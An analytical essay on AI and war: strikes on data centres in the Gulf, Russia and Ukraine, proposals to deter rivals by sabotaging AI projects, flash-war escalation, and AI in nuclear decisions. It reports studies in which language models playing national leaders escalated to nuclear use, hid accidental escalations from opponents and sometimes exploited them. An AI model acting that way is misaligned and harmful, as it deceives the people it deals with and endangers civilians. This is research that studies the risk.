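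Fearon's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Arvania and Belmora can settle if their combined overconfidence is no greater than the total cost of the war. Before the battle, their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 130 percent, 30 points too many, and the war would have cost them 20 points together. If machines cut each side's cost to 2 points, more than 4 points of overconfidence would prevent a deal. To settle after the battle, Belmora would then have to lower its estimate to 34 percent or less, rather than 50.

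The effect depends on whether the two sides are equally powerful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect equal powers to start more small conflicts, any of which could grow. A weaker country that can't cause casualties by fighting a machine army may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because these still hurt the stronger side. That would undermine the second premise, since the war would move to where the stronger side's people are.

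A follow-up paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), adds that governments may look for conflicts in which to test weapons whose value they can't judge in peacetime. If Luzghin is right that Russia uses Ukrainian cities as a test range, that would be an example.

This argument rests mostly on incentives, and the effect could be smaller than it suggests. Cheap drones also help defenders, which may deter some attackers. The prospect of casualties does not restrain every government. Russia invaded Ukraine with soldiers and continued after losing very large numbers of them. The argument is probably strongest for democracies whose voters care a great deal about their own soldiers and much less about a distant war.

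Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield. They think this would make governments more reluctant to fight and leave more witnesses to war crimes. The proposal is uncomfortable because it deliberately puts soldiers at risk to create that reluctance. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest another drawback, which is that a government that loses those soldiers is more likely to retaliate.

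### What Iran hit in the Gulf

Armed forces use data centres to train AI models, analyse intelligence and plan operations, while banks and shops rent computers in the same buildings. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) warned in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that such infrastructure could make war more tempting, because an attacker might do substantial harm by hitting data centres alone.

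On 1 March 2026, the day after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage.

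AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one fails, the others should keep the region running. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the UAE region had three zones and lost two at once, which it was not designed to withstand. Several large banks, two payment firms and the delivery platform Careem reported disruptions. The Bahrain region at first lost only one zone, to a power fault.

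Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March (The National, 2026), and the last reported strike came in early April. In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its whole Bahrain region was in effect offline. Even so, AWS said that most customers had resumed work in regions outside the Gulf, using backups or data they could still copy, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

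Iran's motives seem to have been mixed. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the strikes also served to impose pain and economic costs on America's Gulf allies. The damage in Bahrain may have been incidental, since outsiders can't tell whether the drone narrowly missed the site or had another target.

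There is no public evidence that the strikes weakened any armed force. Destroying a data centre would not stop a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone carries its own small computer. Losing the data centre would matter more for retraining the drone's software, or for running a planning system that needs large computers and a fast connection.

### Is a data centre a lawful target?

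Data centres are subject to the same rules as power stations, but it is much harder to find out what a particular one does for the enemy's forces. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that a centre running military AI or storing intelligence for current operations is a military objective. This status depends on the particular building, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to establish it. Nor is the fact that an army once trained a model there.

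American rules generally require contractors to store military data inside the United States or on US bases, so the Gulf sites probably did not hold the most sensitive material. According to Just Security, the military is more likely to have used them to run AI, since shorter distances reduce delays, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. Iranian state television said the Guards had attacked to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting enemy operations. An attacker must establish that role before the attack, so the statement weakens Iran's legal defence.

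Lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts as civilian harm when the data centre also serves the military. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they don't count damage to a bank's servers there. The Red Cross would count it, and would require the attacker to consider narrower methods, such as a cyber operation against the military's servers. On either view, people losing access to their bank accounts doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

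A data centre can be a military objective even if the military keeps copies of its data elsewhere, according to both Just Security and *Clouds of war* (2026), by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. But Just Security argues that destroying one centre then gives only a small military advantage, so less civilian harm can be justified.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets. An exemption would protect many civilians, but current law has none, and it would be hard to persuade armies to spare a building that runs their enemy's targeting software. Separating military from civilian computing seems more realistic. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon makes portable ones for the Pentagon. But governments such as Israel's say that only the big commercial clouds have the computing power they need.

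A war can also spread to countries that are not fighting if they host military data. An Israeli army unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. UNIDIR warns that a country at war may feel compelled to strike such servers in a neutral state.

### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

On 5 March, four days after the first Gulf strikes, American and Israeli forces reportedly responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran, according to Lawfare. Russia and Ukraine began a similar exchange that autumn. Russian strikes in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that one attack on Kyiv killed at least three people and injured seven, and the strikes cut off 100,000 households.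 Russia said Ukraine's military intelligence had used the site. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that Ukrainian firms responded by moving data abroad, which protects the data but could increase the risk to neutral countries.

In October Ukraine struck three of the six data centres run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and two of them stopped working, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). It is unclear whether the drone that hit the centre in Sasovo was aimed at it or at the surrounding machine-tool plant. Zelensky said Ukraine "always responds in kind", which explains the timing. But the ban on reprisals applies here too, so Ukraine would have to show that Yandex's centres were serving Russian forces.

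Nhamo (2026), in *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road*, argues that an attacker never has to prove which customer's work justified a strike on a data centre, and that the defender can't prove whose work didn't justify it. The law does require the attacker to have evidence, but Nhamo has a point in practice, because cloud companies keep their customers' work secret and outsiders can't check either side's claim.

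Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres first hurt civilians, who had trouble sending email, paying for things and finding their way around. The strikes may also slow Russian AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* states that Yandex's three supercomputers were in the centres Ukraine hit. The supercomputers run on American-designed Nvidia chips, which Russia can't easily replace. In a long war between machines, an attacker would have good reason to look for targets like these.

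There had been at least 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, according to a conservative estimate cited in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by CEOBS, a research group on war and the environment. CEOBS adds that many data centres are in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution when they burn.

### Threatening AI projects to deter their owners

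Some strategists want governments to use this vulnerability to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might dominate the others or lose control of it, so its rivals would have reason to stop the project. If every state expects sabotage, none should rush to build superintelligence.

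Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would start with spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. They want states to make these steps clear in advance and to build large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians.

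Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to see how close a project is to superintelligence. They could miss a breakthrough that needs little computing power, or misread the signs and attack a harmless project. In a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, and warn that attacks on data centres could start a war. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) argue that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, and that the alternatives are worse.

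The strikes of 2026 partly support both sides. Cheap drones put data centres out of action for months, so the threat is credible. But most AWS customers recovered using copies elsewhere, and a well-run AI project would also keep copies. In both wars, an attack on one side's data centres led to attacks on the other's. But these countries were already at war, so we can learn little from these exchanges about threats between China and the United States in peacetime.

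The advice to build far from cities is sensible whatever one thinks of the rest. It would be less useful for ordinary cloud centres, which companies place near their customers to reduce delays.

### Jamming, debris and runaway code

Even machines that attack only other machines can harm people nearby. Jamming, a common defence against drones, also disrupts the satellite navigation that civilians use. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because interference prevented its aircraft from landing safely. A drone that loses its signal may also fly on and come down somewhere unintended.

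Interceptors and drones carry no crew, but they can still kill civilians when they fall to the ground or when an interceptor explodes near an airliner. In November 2022 a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target killed two civilians in the Polish village of Przewodów. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijani airliner was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Its satellite navigation failed, and Russian air-defence missiles exploded near it. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Putin later acknowledged that Russia had fired the missiles at Ukrainian drones.

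Self-spreading code can do damage much further away. The best-documented case is NotPetya, a program that the United States and Britain attribute to Russian military intelligence, though Russia denies responsibility. NotPetya contained no AI, but after its operators released it, it spread to new victims without their help.

The attackers first broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. On 27 June 2017 they sent NotPetya through the program's update system. On each infected computer it collected passwords from memory and used them to log in to other computers on the same network. It also exploited a flaw in Windows, using a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, but passwords from one unpatched computer could give NotPetya access to patched ones. NotPetya then scrambled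 the disks and demanded a ransom, although paying did not bring the data back.

NotPetya's harm to Ukraine was presumably deliberate, and affected banks, government offices and radiation monitoring at Chernobyl. The harm elsewhere came largely through companies that did business in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and lost up to $300 million. It recovered a crucial copy of its network directory from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before NotPetya reached it. The American drug company Merck had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a government stockpile. NotPetya even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, though no deaths are known to have resulted.

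Attackers can limit this kind of harm. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and also spread to computers in many other countries. It did little damage there because its makers had programmed it to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. This required detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant, which an attacker in a hurry may not have.

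## How machine-speed conflict could escalate

No government went to war over the NotPetya cyberattack, despite the damage it did. Attacks on valued assets are unlikely to endanger human survival unless the fighting grows far beyond the original dispute, probably to the point where a government uses nuclear weapons. Machines could contribute to this escalation by fighting faster than people can follow, or more slowly, by giving decision-makers poor information and advice.

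### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it raises the level of violence because it expects to gain. In January 1917 German leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. They expected this to bring the United States into the war, but hoped to starve Britain into making peace first.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts doesn't foresee how the opponent will react. In October 1950 American-led forces crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. Their commander, Douglas MacArthur, thought China was unlikely to intervene, but China sent several hundred thousand soldiers.

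Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had apparently lost their way bombed central London, which Hitler had placed off limits. British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks the German air force was attacking London deliberately. Historians disagree about how far the Berlin raids caused this change.

The kind of escalation matters because the remedies differ. A threat of retaliation may deter a government that is thinking of escalating, but it can't deter a bomber crew that has lost its way.

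Autonomous weapons make accidental and inadvertent escalation harder to tell apart. Suppose a captain sets a ship's missile defences to fire without human approval, and they shoot down an airliner. That is an accident, because nobody intended the shot. But the captain deliberately chose the setting. If the other side sees that change as preparation for an attack and fires first, the escalation is inadvertent.

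Rules for dealing with uncrewed craft are also unsettled. *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, gives the example of an American underwater drone that China seized in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful and said the drone had the legal immunity of a state vessel. CNA also expects governments to provoke one another more readily when they risk no crew.

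### From flash crash to flash war

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to American regulators, an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 percent below the previous day's close.

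A "flash war" would be a similar loop between weapons:

1. Two rivals station autonomous systems close to each other and set them to respond at once, because each fears that the slower side would lose.
2. One system misreads a jammed signal or an unusual manoeuvre as an attack, and fires.
3. The other side's systems fire back, and the first side's software treats this as confirmation that an attack is under way.
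4. Systems nearby detect the shooting and join in.
5. Leaders learn that they have lost ships or bases. They can't tell how the fighting began, and have to decide whether to retaliate.

Such a clash grows if each attack provokes more than one further attack on average, whatever the speed of the replies. To use invented numbers, if the average is 0.8, one attack leads to an exchange of about five in total. If it is 1.2, the twentieth round of replies contains about 38 attacks. Speed determines how long people have to intervene. When people reply once an hour, reaching the twentieth round takes most of a day, and someone may call the other side before then. When machines reply every ten seconds, it takes just over three minutes.

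Each system could work as its designers intended, as the trading program did, so testing them one at a time might not reveal the problem. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2021 that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity" and that some Americans call it "hyperwar". The think tank warns that such a war could also be harder to end.

Nobody can pause a battle on behalf of both sides or undo the sinking of a ship, so the comparison with the stock market is too reassuring in this respect. In the market's case, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

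But war is much slower than trading. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, whereas a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Ships run out of missiles and have to return to port. Officers can use these delays to find out what is happening. Large attacks also usually need a senior person's approval.

The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for weapons and software that react within seconds. In a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, Junichi Fukuda puts cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence in this group. He thinks drone swarms and loitering weapons, which circle while they look for a target, are usually slow enough for people to stay involved.

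A flash war that grew into a catastrophe would probably begin as a brief local clash and escalate through human decisions. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, open an article with a fictional example in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange. Neither side in the example has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and even the leaders are unsure what caused the war.

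### RAND's war game with autonomous forces

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a war game to explore machine-speed conflict in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game is set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it. All sides have AI and autonomous weapons.

Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

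On its AI's advice, China next blockaded one Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans did not understand the purpose, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board.

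Those were the first deaths in the game. Wong recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Once people died, Wong says, "It was a different game after that." China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

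RAND concluded from its wargame that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players' moves suggest that confusion mattered at least as much. A blockade proposed by a machine baffled the Americans, and China may have considered attacks on crewless ships and aircraft a low-risk form of pressure. Both problems could arise even with slow machines. The game also fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that governments react more calmly to losing machines than to losing people, but it shows how that calm could tempt an opponent to go too far.

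RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. China's position in the game was closer to the more dangerous arrangement, but the safer one left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. An armed force that cares more about keeping the initiative than about avoiding escalation may therefore choose the more dangerous arrangement. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, so in a real crisis governments might hand more control to machines just when mistakes would do the most harm.

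RAND calls the study exploratory. Other players might have made other choices, and no one could know how the imagined systems would behave, because neither side had large forces of that kind in 2020. The game shows how a conflict over trade and islands could plausibly become a missile battle, but not how likely that is. The fighting in the game also stopped well short of nuclear war.

### How AI could lead to nuclear use

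AI can affect whether a government fires nuclear weapons even if it cannot launch them itself. RAND noted in 2018 that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is considerably more likely to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons. Most nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control over nuclear use, so the danger depends largely on what those people believe and how long they have to decide.

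A warning system may report an attack that isn't happening. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on high clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Modern software may be much better at telling clouds from missiles. But developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, and an officer may find it harder to overrule a system that has been right for ten years.

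Leaders may also have too little time to check a warning. An American general said in 2018 that the United States would have less than 15 minutes of warning before a North Korean launch, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Software that sorts the incoming data in one minute instead of five would give leaders four more minutes to think, but it could equally lead them to expect a decision four minutes sooner. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in a 2020 article that AI decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a system that reliably detected false alarms would make nuclear war less likely.

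AI may also make a country fear for its ability to retaliate. Russia, China and North Korea keep some missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard to find. If AI could locate the launchers from satellite and other data, these countries might build more missiles, put them on higher alert or fire them early in a crisis.

If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, a country with 10 launchers has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of losing them all. For a country with 100 launchers, the chance is about 0.6 percent. Small arsenals are therefore much more exposed, and their owners have more reason to be nervous. The owner's estimate of the risk matters more than the true figure, because a government that wrongly believes its rival can find every launcher will be as tempted to fire first as one that is right.

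Fear of this kind can also influence which weapons a country builds, so better counterforce targeting by one side could encourage the other to build countervalue weapons. Defense One suggests that Russia might decide it needs weapons that are harder to detect, such as Status-6, a nuclear torpedo now usually called Poseidon. According to RAND, the torpedo would cross the ocean autonomously and strike the American coast, presumably after an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin.

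Finally, a conventional attack may hit something that nuclear forces depend on. Many radars, satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Software that lists air-defence radars as targets may include one that also warns of nuclear attack, and analysts who review hundreds of targets a day may not notice. The country that loses the radar may think its enemy is blinding it before a nuclear strike.

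Ukraine has already hit such targets. In May 2024 its drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that helps detect incoming nuclear missiles. In June 2025 drones hidden in lorries attacked bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia had used these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that this danger is smaller than it seems. But Russia knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and so could not follow up with a nuclear strike. Russian or Chinese leaders could not rule out a nuclear strike after a similar American attack.

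### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they play national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to escalating suddenly, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), models and national security experts separately played the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

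A newer experiment, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), attracted much more attention. (This is not the Payne who wrote about McNamara's standard.) Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each game, the two sides led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

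In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number between -95 and 1000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

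Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

The best-known result is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games. This does not mean that each model used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, because a game counts as soon as either side crosses the line. The rates for individual models are lower:

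| | Reached 450 or higher ("tactical use") | Reached 850 or higher ("strategic threat") | Reached 1000 (strategic nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, per game | 95% | 76% | three instances in all |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Even 95 percent may be slightly too high, because the category covers every action numbered 450 or above, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats rather than strikes. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would apparently count as having used a nuclear weapon.

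None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. A real adviser that never recommended a concession would be alarming, since ending a crisis often requires somebody to give something up. But the rules gave territory to the more forceful side, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede.

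Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to make the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It reached 450 or higher in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 percent of the games with deadlines. In one exchange, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

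The games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain all of this. Some of the prompts came close to recommending nuclear use. In one story, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Another included the line that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction.

### Accidents and cities

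Two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war happened by accident. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, the simulation had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action had changed learned that the change was an accident.

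GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, once, in the scenario that rewarded striking first.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. They were likely in any game that lasted ten turns, because a 10 percent risk each turn adds up to a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. The prompt asked the models to consider revealing an accident, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. An experienced diplomat would probably have tried to explain at least once. Some models tried to exploit the mistake, and opponents treated accidents as evidence of aggressive intent.

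The models distinguished to some extent between military targets and populations, but much of that distinction was built into the menu of options. The lower nuclear options specified strikes on military targets. The option at 850 threatened major cities, and only the highest option destroyed them. A model therefore could not choose a small attack on a city or a very large attack on missile bases.

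In 10 of its 14 games, Claude Sonnet 4 stopped at exactly 850, the option that the menu described as targeting major cities. It often threatened cities this way but never attacked them. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly threatened the enemy's "population centers". GPT-5.2 wrote that its strikes would avoid such places, and Payne says that it never explicitly threatened civilians. But it also chose the option at 850, so its restraint was clearer in its wording than in its choices.

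GPT-5.2 limited its campaign of tactical strikes to military targets in the disputed territory, but the accident turned it into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A preference for counterforce targeting does little to protect cities if the weapons or orders do not have the effect the decision-maker intended.

### Are these really war games?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such experiments should not be classed as war games. Both study nuclear crises using war games with human players. They see a war game as a way to learn how people think under pressure, so in their view a game without people provides data about language models but not about how human leaders would behave.

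They also think the models' aggression was predictable. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts therefore learns mainly from the exaggerated statements.

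Payne's paper already answers part of Panda and Reddie's criticism. Payne calls for comparing models with human reasoning before using them to study human crises, and presents the results partly as a study of "machine psychology", which Panda and Reddie accept as a legitimate subject. Their criticism is strongest against people who cite the 95 percent figure as a forecast of how governments would behave. It is much weaker if the question is what a language model might recommend to a general, because answering that requires data about language models.

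The explanation from training texts is plausible but incomplete, because the three models were presumably trained on much of the same strategic literature yet behaved very differently. Panda and Reddie also appear to misread Payne when they credit him with the idea that training on human feedback makes models prone to escalate, but Payne suggests that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Rivera's results fit Payne's suggestion, since the model that escalated most was the only one without such training.

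### The same model, three different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios written by specialists. Each prompt was repeated five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

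The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of these answers. Nearly all of those were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This study counts nuclear use by decision, while Payne counts it by game, which could account for a large part of the apparent gap between their results. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. Differences in prompts and scoring probably account for much of the rest.

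The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share of nuclear options also varied by country, averaging 31 percent across models when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

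Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the prompt can matter. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. Four of the nine models, three of them versions of Claude, launched much less often in Japanese in at least one situation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 90 percent in English to 43 percent in Japanese when Alpha was losing badly. The table gives the figures for two of the others:

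| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English | Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in while Alpha was winning easily. Given an English prompt, the model launched 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning referred more often to moral costs and millions of lives. Touchent suggests that this reflects how Japanese texts describe nuclear weapons. That explanation is attractive but hard to test without access to the training data.

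The models did not reliably show restraint in other languages. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched every time in French and Portuguese, even when it was winning easily. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. A Claude model wrote the translations, so small differences in wording may explain part of the effect of language.

All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in 64 percent of its games, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The settings were not identical, but the situation and the instructions clearly matter a great deal. Calling GPT-5.2 safe or aggressive makes little sense without describing the situation it was in and what it was asked to do.

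Users can also make a model less likely to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Adding 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does suggest that some of the alarming behaviour is easy to reduce, but an equally short instruction to win by a deadline might make it worse.

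### What simulated play can show about a real command system

These experiments cannot be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The researchers chose how often accidents happened, what counted as winning and which options the models had, and different choices would have changed the rates. The models had no families in the cities they threatened, and they could not ask an ally for advice or refuse to take another turn.

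Simulations can identify faults that engineers should look for in a real system. Payne's results give an armed force good reason to test whether its planning software becomes more aggressive near a deadline, and whether it would suggest telling an enemy about an accident. The results from Touchent are a reason to repeat such tests in every language the software will use. One failure in a simulation proves that the fault can occur, but it doesn't show how often the fault would occur in service.

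None of these studies tested how people respond to advice from a real AI model, although the person who receives the advice is the most important part of a real command system. RAND's players were people, but the AI systems in their game were imaginary. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues tested real models but had no human players or comparison group. A more useful experiment would give officers a crisis, let some of them consult a model, and compare their decisions with those of officers working alone. It should also use the complete system an armed force intends to buy because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, the system's instructions, documents and tools may change how the model behaves.

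Such an experiment could show whether officers notice bad advice. They might reject unjustified advice to make a nuclear threat, or accept it because the software has been right about everything else that week. An officer who asks a question once can't see that the same model would give different advice if asked again. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but a leader with less than 15 minutes of warning may not have time to work out which answer to trust.

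## From destroyed assets to a threat to human survival

A leader who acted on bad advice could start a war that killed millions of people but left humanity far from extinction. The damage could stop at any of four levels, and reaching each one would require different conditions.

### Four outcomes

In a regional disaster, one country or a few neighbours lose a large share of their people or of the services they depend on, while the rest of the world keeps functioning and can send help. Conventional war can cause such a disaster. Much of Germany and Japan lay in ruins in 1945, and both were rich again within a generation.

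A global catastrophe does severe harm on every continent. Some researchers set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 830 million people today. No army can bomb everywhere at once, so a war would probably reach this threshold only through something that spreads by itself, such as disease, smoke in the upper atmosphere or a breakdown in the food trade.

Destruction leads to civilisational collapse only if recovery also fails. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people around 1350, but towns, courts and markets survived. Recovery might be harder for a modern economy, because the factories that make electrical transformers need electricity themselves.

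Humans would go extinct only if everyone died, including islanders, submarine crews and farmers who have never had mains electricity. If a disaster killed 99.99 percent of today's 8.3 billion people, 830,000 would survive.

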